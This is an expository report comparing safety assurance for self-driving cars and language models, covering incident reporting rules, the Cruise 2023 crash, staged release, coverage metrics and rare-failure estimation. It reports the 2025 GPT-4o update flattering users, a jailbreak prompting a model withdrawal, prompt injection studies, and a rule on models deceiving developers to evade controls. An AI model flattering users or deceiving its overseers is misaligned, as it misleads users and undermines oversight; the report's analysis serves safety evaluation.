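### What developers must report

The EU's rules for automated vehicles require manufacturers to compare experience on the road with the safety case. Under the original 2022 text, a manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay of any collision during automated driving that causes an injury needing medical help, sets off an airbag or causes damage above a certain threshold. It must report certain other problems that it needs to remedy within one month, such as a vehicle driving outside its ODD or failing to come to a safe stop. Each year it must also show that the fleet's record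 is consistent with the safety performance assessed before release.

Ciuffo and colleagues recommend that the yearly report include the distance and hours driven, so that authorities can turn counts into rates. They also recommend that the authority and the manufacturer agree on safety performance indicators. If a serious risk appears, the authority may recommend restricting or suspending operation immediately.

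The new UN rules also rely on monitoring after release. A draft adopted in January 2026 required manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Governments have six months from 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185, according to the United Nations (2026), and more than a fifth of them would have to object to stop it.

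In October 2026 the European Commission proposed improving the reporting rules by adding leading indicators, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and an explicit way for findings to lead to a review of the approval. A British paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs describes the definition of "critical occurrence" as logically inconsistent. These gaps are serious because the rules depend heavily on monitoring, and a manufacturer and an authority could disagree about whether an event was reportable.

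Language model developers monitor their systems by running classifiers on users' requests, investigating suspicious accounts, paying for reports of jailbreaks and reading complaints. Their legal reporting duties concern severe harm. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice gives deadlines for the initial report. California has its own reporting deadlines.

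| Rules | Incident | Deadline after the developer learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
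| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

Nearly all of these are lagging indicators. California's list includes one warning sign, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. None of the duties requires a developer to name the claims in its safety case and report when evidence contradicts one.

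In some cases, a developer could report how often its safeguards failed after release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten. It could count the days on which such a jailbreak was known to work and publish the total, though the count would miss jailbreaks that attackers kept to themselves.

### Cruise, October 2023

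On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran her over at about 19 mph, then stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for a report that Cruise published in January 2024. The car had misclassified the impact as a collision from the side. Its software was designed to pull over after that kind of collision to clear the road, which is sensible after a minor collision with another car. One of the car's cameras had detected the woman's legs, but the car lost track of her and drove on with her underneath.

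A scenario catalogue could include "pedestrian steps into the road" and still miss this sequence, because the second, avoidable part of the accident depended on what the car did after a collision that its software had misinterpreted. Cruise estimated in its recall notice that without a repair, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven about five million driverless miles. If the estimate is right, the chance of such a collision within that distance was between 5 and 39 per cent, so a clean record up to that day would have been weak evidence of safety.

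A leading indicator might have given a warning. Cruise could have had people review every minor collision and count how often the car misjudged where it had been hit. That would have tested the assumption behind pulling over, without requiring anyone to be under the car. But someone would have had to recognize in advance that the assumption was important.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped operating driverless cars across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Cruise never recovered commercially, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

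The case also shows how much monitoring depends on the reporting company's honesty. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to the federal safety regulator. It later admitted to submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, agreed with poor ideas and encouraged their anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

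*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before its release, the update did well in offline tests and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test that measured flattery, and it decided that the favourable numbers outweighed the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

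OpenAI thinks that several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The user trial probably shared this weakness, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. A trial with a hundred times as many users would have given a more precise result that was just as misleading.

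OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when its metrics looked good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on checks and offer an early trial to users willing to give feedback. These changes address the failure well. In UL 4600's terms, OpenAI had relied on an unstated claim that the model's answers served its users, but its indicator for that claim measured whether users were pleased.

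Monitoring worked quickly here because the failure was visible in ordinary conversation and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Because it had so many users, a very large number of people had also used the model by the time OpenAI reacted.

The closest parallel from 2026 is the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that the bug bounty had missed. As with GPT-4o, people who weren't part of the company's own tests exposed the failure. Anthropic had concluded that the safeguards were robust enough, but didn't specify what kind of jailbreak would overturn that conclusion. A severity threshold agreed beforehand would have made it easier to judge whether withdrawal was the right response.

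### What monitoring cannot see

A developer can only monitor what it records. In April 2026, SAE, an engineering standards body, noted that the UN text does not require a report when a car completes its emergency stop in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way there. Cruise's case would be reportable anyway because its car injured someone while pulling over. But the same mistake might not be reportable if it hurt no one, even though a leading indicator should pick up such cases.

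Recording equipment has limits too. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a paper by vehicle makers and suppliers, three of the events that trigger data recording on heavy vehicles are unreliable signs of a crash. One of these triggers, sudden deceleration, is too sensitive for storing detailed data over several months.

Monitoring after release is harder for language models than for self-driving cars, because the harm usually happens outside the conversation. A crash leaves a damaged car, but a developer may see nothing more after a user gets instructions for a weapon. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will keep no record of their requests. Developers who publish a model's weights can't see most of its use and can't withdraw the model. Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing, as with the eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers.

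### Staged release

Defenders of monitoring accept that it relies on failures that have already happened, so they argue that the developer should limit how many people are exposed at first. Wagner and Carlan write that all indicators should be within their thresholds when a car enters service, although confidence in them will be low at first for lack of data and will grow with the fleet. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the response may go as far as grounding every car while engineers look for the cause.

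To estimate what monitoring achieves, suppose a system fails dangerously once in a million miles, the developer recognises the first failure immediately, and stopping the fleet takes three days.

| Fleet's miles per day | Average wait for the first failure | Further failures before the fleet stops | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 days | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100,000 | 10 days | 0.3 | 1.3 |
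| 1 million | 1 day | 3 | 4 |
| 10 million | 2.4 hours | 30 | 31 |

Starting with a small release prevents almost all repeats of a failure, but it doesn't prevent the first one. Learning from that first failure is acceptable if it is a scraped bumper or a flattering answer. A failure that could kill thousands of people has to be prevented the first time, and only a leading indicator, a measurable warning sign that appears before the failure, could help with that.

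The early stages of a release also have to resemble the later ones. A fleet that starts on wide, dry streets gathers little evidence about driving in a crowded city centre. Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses, for instance, could appear only where its cars encountered them. Developers of language models often begin with vetted customers, which works well for finding mistakes but poorly for finding misuse, because vetting keeps out the people most likely to attempt it.

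Wagner and Carlan also warn developers against setting low standards for the first release on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. Developers should instead use the evidence from testing to decide how large the first stage may be.

In the running example, 1,000 clean runs support a limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate. If real use resembles the tests, the next 1,000 uses should produce no more than about three failures on average. If they produce none, the developer has 2,000 clean runs, the limit falls to 0.15 per cent, and the next stage can have 2,000 uses at the same risk. The number of uses can double at each stage as long as there are no failures. This plan is reasonable if three failures are tolerable. If the harm is so severe that the developer will accept only a 1 per cent chance of it in the next stage, 1,000 clean runs justify about three uses.

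## Whether the inputs can be listed, and how coverage is measured

Automotive engineers and red teamers disagree about whether anyone can list what a system will encounter in use. Standards writers for automated cars think engineers can list the categories of scenario a car will meet, whereas chatbot users can type anything. This matters because a coverage percentage can only be calculated against a list that someone has written.

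### Scoring driving data with tags

Engineers often extract test scenarios from recorded driving, so they need to know whether the recordings include enough of the ODD. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, propose a score for this. Engineers choose a set of scenario categories, such as cut-ins, and a set of tags for other relevant features, such as a truck nearby. They also choose n, the number of scenarios they want for each pairing of a tag with a category. If N is the number they have recorded for a pairing, the score is

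coverage = sum of min(n, N) over all pairings / (n × number of pairings)

No pairing can contribute more than n, so thousands of recordings of one situation can't make up for a shortage of another. The counts below are a small part of the results from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Tag | Following a car at steady speed | Cut-in ahead | Merging into an occupied lane |
|---|---|---|---|
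| Truck nearby | 81,475 | 2,273 | 734 |
| Vehicle alongside on the left | 4,952 | 161 | 17 |
| Vehicle changing lane to the left | 6,771 | 2,090 | 13 |

With n = 10, all nine pairings have enough scenarios and coverage is 100 per cent. With n = 100, seven pairings contribute 100 each and the other two contribute 17 and 13, so coverage is 730/900, or 81 per cent. With n = 1,000, coverage falls to 66 per cent. The recordings are the same in all three calculations, so anyone who quotes the score in a safety case also has to justify the choice of n.

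The full test used 18 tags and 10 categories. The HighD dataset contains more than 40,000 km of driving, and de Gelder and colleagues treated each of its roughly 110,000 vehicles in turn as the car under test. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios and found every tag at least 10 times in every category, so by this measure, with n = 10, the data covered everything on the list.

They then checked the list by calculating the share of recorded moments that fell within at least one scenario. This time-based coverage was about 75 per cent. In the remaining moments, either no other vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions or there was no other vehicle. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead raised coverage to 100 per cent.

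Driving with no vehicle ahead is usually easy, so this gap was probably not dangerous. But the tag-based score could not have revealed it, because that score leaves out any moment that fits no category. The time-based score can be high even when the categories describe almost nothing. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", which together would cover every moment. The score would also rise if a faulty detection program reported cut-ins that never happened.

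A third measure is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. It was 100 per cent for vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but dropped substantially when the researchers included neighbouring lanes. None of the ten categories gave a main part to a vehicle two lanes away, although such a vehicle may be about to move into the gap the car is heading for.

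All these scores follow an earlier proposal that a coverage metric should be a percentage and that testers should be able to reach 100 per cent in practice. This rules out measuring coverage by counting failures, since nobody knows how many there are in total. The scores therefore measure how much of a list testers have covered and cannot measure what the list leaves out.

Engineers can use an existing list instead of writing their own. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 types of conflict from the SHRP2 study of everyday driving, including rear-end crashes and turns across another vehicle's path. People label a small number of video clips, a large vision-language model learns to label more, and a small model then learns to predict those labels from sensor data that the car's software has already processed. This reduces the human work and computing needed for labelling,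 but the list describes conflicts that human drivers get into and was not designed for mistakes peculiar to automated cars, such as Cruise's car pulling over with a pedestrian underneath. If the car's perception misses a cyclist, a coverage record built from that perception may also miss the cyclist.

### Covering combinations

Many failures happen only when several conditions occur together, such as rain, darkness and a pedestrian in black. If engineers describe a scenario with 10 factors, such as weather, light and road layout, and give each factor 5 values, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, which is too many to run as full tests.

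Combinatorial testing aims only to include every combination of values for any two factors at least once. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 1,125. A single test includes 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. Mathematicians call such a set of tests a covering array, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 29 as the smallest possible number of tests for seven factors with five values each.

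A developer who runs 40 such tests can report 100 per cent pairwise coverage. The table shows the maximum share of larger combinations that those tests could include.

| Factors combined | Possible combinations | Most that 40 tests can include |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 100% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 32% |
| 4 | 131,250 | 6.4% |
| All 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.0004% |

Testing pairs of values can find many software failures because most depend on very few factors. NIST, the American standards institute, gives the example of a program that fails only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, in LogiGear Magazine, reports that in one web server a single value triggered about 40 per cent of failures, a pair triggered another 30 per cent, and three or fewer values triggered almost 90 per cent in total. Pairwise tests of that server would have reliably found about 70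 per cent of the failures, and the rest only by luck.

NIST has not seen a failure that took more than six factors to trigger, and considers tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive" within reason. But the number of tests rises quickly. For ten factors with six values each, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists 3,713 tests to cover every four-way combination.

Some evidence also counts against the rule. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), a study of train control software, found signs that faults may involve more factors than earlier studies had suggested, and warned that even four-way testing might not give reasonable assurance. That software's behaviour also depended on timing and exact continuous values, as a car's does. NIST's evidence comes from conventional programs, in which a failure often depends on a few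 conditions written by a programmer. A neural network combines thousands of input values at every step, so developers need separate evidence that its failures depend on only a few of them.

Some researchers combine several kinds of coverage into one score. *WM-Cov*, for example, takes a weighted average of single-feature coverage and pair coverage. The manufacturer described earlier tested all ten scenario types and all five kinds of weather, but only 14 of the 50 combinations, so its coverage is 100 per cent for single features and 28 per cent for pairs. With equal weights the combined score is 64 per cent, and with nine-tenths of the weight on single features it is 93 per cent. An assessor would learn more from the separate figures.

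Combinatorial coverage also does not account for how common each combination is. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, while a tester with the opposite mix measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats to every three dogs, and if either tester had weighted their results by that ratio, they would have obtained the correct figure for Germany, 90.7 per cent.

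Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the list of situations in an ODD, including dependencies such as snow being more likely in winter, and samples tests from the resulting distribution. This would correct much of what a plain coverage score gets wrong, but engineers have to estimate how often each listed situation occurs, which takes more knowledge than listing the situations. They also can't assign a frequency to a situation they haven't thought of.

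### Are the scenario categories complete?

*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found no commonly agreed definition of a complete set of driving scenarios. Completeness was also the least discussed of the six kinds of scenario metric it covers. One proposal it reviews calls a set of categories complete when the set adequately captures all relevant driving situations, but does not explain "adequately".

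In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) object that tags depend heavily on expert knowledge and cannot reveal scenarios they don't describe. They instead used a neural network to group similar scenarios in the HighD recordings, and produced catalogues of 64, 128 and 253 categories from the same data. They then used the coupon collector model to estimate how many recordings engineers would need to be 95 per cent confident of seeing every category, including a hypothetical new one.

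| Categories | New category 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The network learned from 9,841 scenarios. By the standard in the first column, that is more than enough for the 64-category catalogue but about a third of what the 128-category one needs. Whether the recordings are complete therefore depends on how finely the researchers divide them.

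The jump from 3,853 to 29,986 probably comes from very rare categories that the researchers already knew about. If a category contains one of the 9,841 scenarios, engineers need about 29,500 recordings for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence about unknown categories. The researchers had also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common, so the category frequencies do not match real motorway traffic.

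A small catalogue needs less data but puts dissimilar scenarios in the same category. In the larger catalogues, each category's typical example resembled its members more closely. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that there is not yet a reliable metric for choosing the number of categories. Until there is one, anyone claiming that a catalogue is complete should also report results for a finer one.

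Even a complete catalogue would need updating as fleets of automated cars grow. Most scenario tests put a single automated car among simulated traffic. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues argue in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that these tests miss dangerous situations that arise when several automated cars react to one another. Such situations will become more common, and recordings of human drivers contain none of them.

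### Measuring the coverage of prompts

Researchers who attack language models mostly measure how often the attacks succeed, and seldom how varied they are. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 (87 per cent) reported an attack success rate, while at most 12 (16 per cent) reported any measure of variety. Eight used Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the prompts share, three used another measure of similarity, and one measured diversity across several dimensions.

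For language models, the closest equivalent to a scenario catalogue is a harm taxonomy, a list of subjects on which a model should not help. *ASTRAL* (2025) builds a grid of test prompts by combining 14 harm categories with writing styles, such as slang or misspelling, and persuasion techniques. It suggests adding features such as language, and using combinatorial testing to pick a manageable subset. The resulting coverage score is open to the same doubts as one for driving, including whether three-way combinations matter.

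The labels on such a grid can also mislead. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) warns that a reader who finds a well-made safety resource in Kiswahili may conclude that somebody has evaluated "Kiswahili safety". The resource may test only whether an AI agent commits fraud or leaks private data, and not cover hate speech or jailbreaks. The prompts within a category may also be unlike those a real attacker would write. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that the AdvBench and HarmBench test suites are full of openly incriminating phrases such as "commit identity theft", which even unskilled criminals rarely use. A model could learn to refuse such phrases and still help someone who words the request more carefully.

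Other measures start from the attacks that worked. *AutoPI* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. It defines coverage as the share of techniques in a taxonomy that produced at least one success. An attacker who breaks many tasks with a single technique has a high success rate but low coverage. Coverage tends to rise with the number of successes, so the study compares attackers at equal numbers of successes. The study also used the taxonomy to generate the attacks, so it checks the result with a measure that doesn't depend on the taxonomy.

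This kind of coverage helps a developer see how many different weaknesses a model has, but it is not good evidence of thorough testing. If a model resists every attack, the score is zero whether the red team tried two techniques or two hundred. For a safety case, the developer also needs to report the techniques that failed.

Researchers can avoid a taxonomy by turning each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) groups the successful prompts among 1,024 attacks by similarity and counts the groups. *OpenRT* (2026) averages the distance between successful prompts, which can hide how few groups there are. For example, two equally large groups of near-identical prompts, 0.8 apart, have an average distance of about 0.4. Ten such groups, each 0.4 apart, have an average of about 0.36, so the measure rates two kinds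 of attack as more diverse than ten. Counting groups avoids this problem, but the count depends on the similarity threshold, which *Stable-GFlowNet* sets at 0.7.

*RACC* (2026) identifies concepts related to safety in a language model's internal activity and measures how many of them, separately and in combination, a set of prompts activates. Harmless prompts don't count, because the purpose is to test whether the model rejects harmful ones. Testers could use this score to discover that a thousand differently worded prompts activate the same few concepts. However, the score measures coverage only of the concepts that the researchers extracted.

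All these methods are better for comparing two sets of prompts than for establishing what share of possible attacks a red team has tried. Benchmarks have the same problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81 per cent tested only risks their designers had defined in advance.

### Why a road is easier to list than a conversation

Car developers have two advantages. First, they can shorten the list of situations by excluding snow, unmapped streets or speeds above 60 km/h from the operational design domain (ODD). Second, other road users mostly want to avoid a crash. They do strange things, but they rarely study a car's software to find a manoeuvre it can't handle. A situation missing from the list therefore does harm roughly in proportion to how often it comes up by chance.

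A general chatbot has neither advantage. Its developer invites people to ask about anything, in any language, and some of them look for inputs the developer missed. They can reuse any they find as often as they like and share them with others. They can also invent new kinds of input, such as a private code taught to the model during the conversation, so a list of inputs can be out of date within a day of release.

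The developer does control the list of harms to prevent. A company can decide that its model must not help with nerve agents and check that every red-team campaign includes them. It is therefore reasonable to ask that testing cover the listed harms, even though it can't cover every way of requesting them. This favours safeguards that examine the model's answers, because a filter can recognise a dangerous answer even if the developer didn't anticipate the question. Attackers can disguise answers too, but they then have to get the model to produce a disguised answer that is still useful to them.

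The advantage of cars is also smaller than it first appears, because excluding fog from an ODD does not prevent the car from encountering it. *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner and Stettinger, 2024) distinguishes the ODD from the area where the car is actually used, which can include conditions outside the ODD. The paper calls this surrounding world an "open context", which keeps changing and which designers cannot fully describe in advance.

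### Features that no catalogue lists

A catalogue should include every feature that can change how the car responds. The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues gives the colour of the vehicle ahead as an example, which a complete scenario has to specify only if the system responds to it. Engineers can look up which features matter when the rules are written by hand, but with a learned system they usually have to find out by testing, so they can't finish the catalogue before testing begins.

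*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight openly available autopilots, four with separate modules for tasks such as planning and four end-to-end AI systems. In one scenario, an AI autopilot merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, 45 metres from the merge point, the autopilot waited for both. Waiting was safe, but the second car should have made no difference. Earlier tests cited in the paper found autopilots that passed a test and then failed it when the testers rotated the whole layout on the map, keeping every distance and speed the same, although few engineers would think to list compass direction as a feature of a cut-in.

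Li and colleagues also tested an assumption behind coverage, that a car that passes a test would also pass if it started from any situation it went through during that test. For example, if a car braking from 30 metres per second stops in time, it should also be able to stop when it starts at 27.5 metres per second with the distance it had left at that speed. Seven of the eight autopilots did not brake consistently in this way. Apollo needed 26 metres more when it started at 27.5 metres per second than when it had slowed to that speed from 30.

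Testers also often assume that a car that passes a hard test will pass an easier one. In at least one type of scenario, each of the four AI autopilots failed easier tests after passing harder ones. This happened in 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of test cases in the affected scenario types. Among the modular autopilots, only Apollo did this, in 3.9 per cent of its lane-change tests. The braking results, however, show that the problem is not limited to end-to-end AI. Commercial systems may be more consistent than these eight, but a manufacturer should show that its own software behaves consistently within a range of speeds before counting the whole range as covered by one test.

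Weissensteiner and Stettinger include part of this uncertainty in their method. They divide each continuous parameter into bins, test examples from the bins, and propose acceptance criteria that account for both the share covered and the variation that binning introduces. They still prefer coverage to a search for failures as evidence about the whole ODD, because such a search cannot support a general statement about it. That objection is fair, but a coverage claim supports a general statement only if the situations within each bin are alike.

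### Giving a language model a design domain

Language model developers can also narrow the inputs. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones, which have a fixed scope of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. For example, the developer of an assistant that books train tickets can list what a customer may want to do, such as book, change or cancel a ticket, and test these requests in combination much as an automotive engineer would.

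How well this works depends on what enforces the limit. The easiest method is to instruct the model to discuss nothing but trains. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests whether models obey this kind of instruction, using 3,351 off-topic requests for each permitted use and more than 220,000 tests in total. But refusing off-topic requests is itself learned behaviour, so it can fail on an unlisted input like any other learned behaviour. Even if a model refused all 3,351 requests, by the rule of three it could still accept up to about 1 in 1,100 requests of that kind, and attackers would look for any exceptions.

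Restricting the tools is more reliable. If the train-booking assistant has no means of sending email, no prompt can make it send one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes another option, training a system on limited data for one task so that it lacks wider abilities. Most products built on a general model do not have this protection. The booking assistant may still be able to provide a great deal of information about chemistry, and its developer has to rely on refusals and filters to keep users from getting it.

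How easy a system is to cover depends on whether something outside the learned system limits what can reach it or what it can do. A narrow assistant with few tools may therefore be easier to cover than a car in city traffic, and a car that relies on one large neural network may be harder to cover than its ODD suggests.

### What 45 of 50 cells establishes

In the running example, 1,000 runs fell in 45 of 50 cells, so catalogue coverage is 90 per cent. An assessor can conclude that the tester tried each of those 45 kinds of situation at least once, and ask about the five empty cells. This is especially useful if the empty cells have something in common, such as all being at night or all in one language.

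The figure does not show how thoroughly the tester examined each cell. Suppose one cell received 560 runs and the other 44 received 10 each. If the assessor wants at least 20 runs per cell, de Gelder and colleagues' formula gives (20 + 440)/1,000, or 46 per cent. An even spread would not be enough for strong claims about single cells either. If the 1,000 clean runs after the repair were spread evenly over the 45 cells, each would have about 22, and the system could still fail in up to 13 per cent of runs in any given cell, at 95 per cent confidence.

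The 90 per cent coverage figure also depends on which features the catalogue includes. If its 50 cells ignore the time of day and the tester ran every test in daylight, adding a day or night label doubles the number of cells to 100 and cuts coverage to 45 per cent.

Above all, the share of cells is not the share of use. Let w be the share of real use that falls in the five empty cells. If the clean runs represent the rest of real use, they limit its failure rate to 0.3 per cent. With no tests in the empty cells, a cautious assessor has to assume that the system could always fail there, so the overall limit is

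0.3% × (1 − w) + w

The limit is 0.8 per cent if the empty cells make up 0.5 per cent of use, and 10.3 per cent if they make up 10 per cent, their share of the catalogue. A car manufacturer can estimate w from traffic data, and can reduce it by excluding those conditions from the ODD, provided the car recognises them and stays out. For a public chatbot, traffic gives an estimate of w for ordinary users, but an attacker who discovers an empty cell can make w equal to 1.

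## Whether failures found by search predict failures in use

Even a complete list of failures would not show how often a system will fail in use. Most runs in a search deliberately target situations where failures are expected, so the failures found are not a representative sample of what passengers or users will experience. Some researchers correct for this bias mathematically. The correction can be very accurate, but it covers only situations the search has reached, and it assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

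### Importance sampling

The correction is called importance sampling. The tester gives each run a weight:

weight = probability of the run in real use / probability of the run in the search

The estimated failure rate in use is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a search creates a particular situation, such as a van cutting in on a wet bend, in half of its 1,000 runs, while real use meets it once in 100,000. The car fails in 100 of those 500 runs and in none of the others. Each of the 500 runs has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimated failure rate in use is

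100 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶

The failure rate in ordinary traffic is one in 500,000 runs. The raw failure rate in the search was 10 per cent, 50,000 times higher. A tester sampling ordinary traffic would need about 50 million runs to see 100 such failures.

To weight the runs, the tester has to know both probabilities. A program can record how likely it was to choose each run, but a person improvising jailbreaks can't say how likely they were to type a particular prompt. In the running example, 60 of the 1,000 runs failed, but without weights that 6 per cent is compatible with almost any failure rate in use.

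### Situations the search misses

The estimate leaves out failures in any situation that the search never creates. Suppose low sun hides a traffic light once in 10,000 runs of real use, the same car always fails when this happens, and the search never creates that situation. The true failure rate is then about 50 times the estimate. The tester would have no warning of this, because the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be only about 19 per cent either way. That margin reflects only chance variation in the runs that took place.

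*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) states the formal condition that anything that can happen in use must have some chance of appearing in the search. In practice, a tiny chance is not enough. Suppose a situation makes up 1 in 1,000 runs of real use, the search visits it once in 100,000 runs, and the system always fails in it. Each visit is then given a weight of 100, because the search reaches the situation 100 times less often than real use does. About 99 in 100 campaigns of 1,000 runs would miss the situation, and the other would find it and raise its estimate by 10 percentage points. The estimates would be correct on average, but nearly all of them would be too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

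Testers can limit how much a single failure distorts the estimate by drawing a fixed share of the runs from real use. If half do, no weight can exceed 2. However, 500 ordinary runs would probably not include a once-in-10,000 situation like low sun. By the rule of three, 500 clean runs only rule out missed failures that make up more than about 0.6 per cent of use.

### Adaptive stress testing

Some searches take probability into account from the start. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail a method of the same name, in which a program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as wind, sensor noise and the movements of other vehicles. The program learns by trial and error to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. Probability matters because a search can make almost any car crash, for example by having an oncoming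 driver swerve into the car's lane at the last moment, which few drivers do.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, and reported the most likely near misses to its developers. A variant searches for situations where a new system fails and an older one does not. The variant would be useful for checking a developer's claim that a product is no worse than its predecessor.

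The overall probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path to failure. If that path has a probability of 1 in a billion, and a million other paths each have a probability of 1 in 10 billion, the total is about 1 in 10,000. A search that reports only the most likely path would then have found a hundred-thousandth of the risk.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method also tends to produce crashes no driver could have avoided, and to find the same types of failure repeatedly. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge of driving into the search. Repetition can be hard to spot. Li and colleagues discuss a set of 52 driving scenarios in which only 4 were distinct, and the other 48 differed only in objects that didn't affect how the car should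 drive.

Most earlier demonstrations used simple academic driving software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and a second search method to a commercial self-driving truck system. Both methods found simulated collisions during merges and cut-ins that ordinary random simulation missed. Engineers can learn from these collisions, but their absence from the random simulations suggests that they are rare. Li and colleagues criticise driving studies that report failure rates from such tests without showing that the rates reflect real-world outcomes.

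### Accelerated driving tests

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan used importance sampling to get actual crash rates from a biased search. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, they built simulated motorway traffic from recordings of real drivers. The surrounding cars behaved normally except at selected moments, when one of them could make a dangerous move, such as a sudden cut-in. The program chose the move by multiplying how common each manoeuvre is in real traffic by how likely it was to cause a crash. It altered fewer than 2 per cent of the nearby cars' manoeuvres.

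In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the surrounding vehicles' moves and tested a real car on two tracks amid virtual traffic. The table shows how many tests each approach needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30 per cent.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | With dangerous moves | Speed-up |
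|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first simulated car | 43.9 million | 87,400 | About 500 times |
| 2021, second simulated car | 141 million | 23,200 | About 6,000 times |
| 2023, simulation, 400-metre drives on two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | About 2,100 times |
| 2023, simulation, 25-kilometre drives on three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | About 940 times |
| 2023, real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
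| 2023, real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

In the 400-metre drives of 2023, the car crashed in about 3.2 of every 1,000 tests with dangerous moves, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million in ordinary simulated traffic. Without the weights, the crash rate from the dangerous tests was about 20,000 times too high. After reweighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the tests, even for separate types of crash, which is strong evidence that the reweighting works. The test-track results are harder to check because nobody can put a real car through 25 million tests to measure the rate directly.

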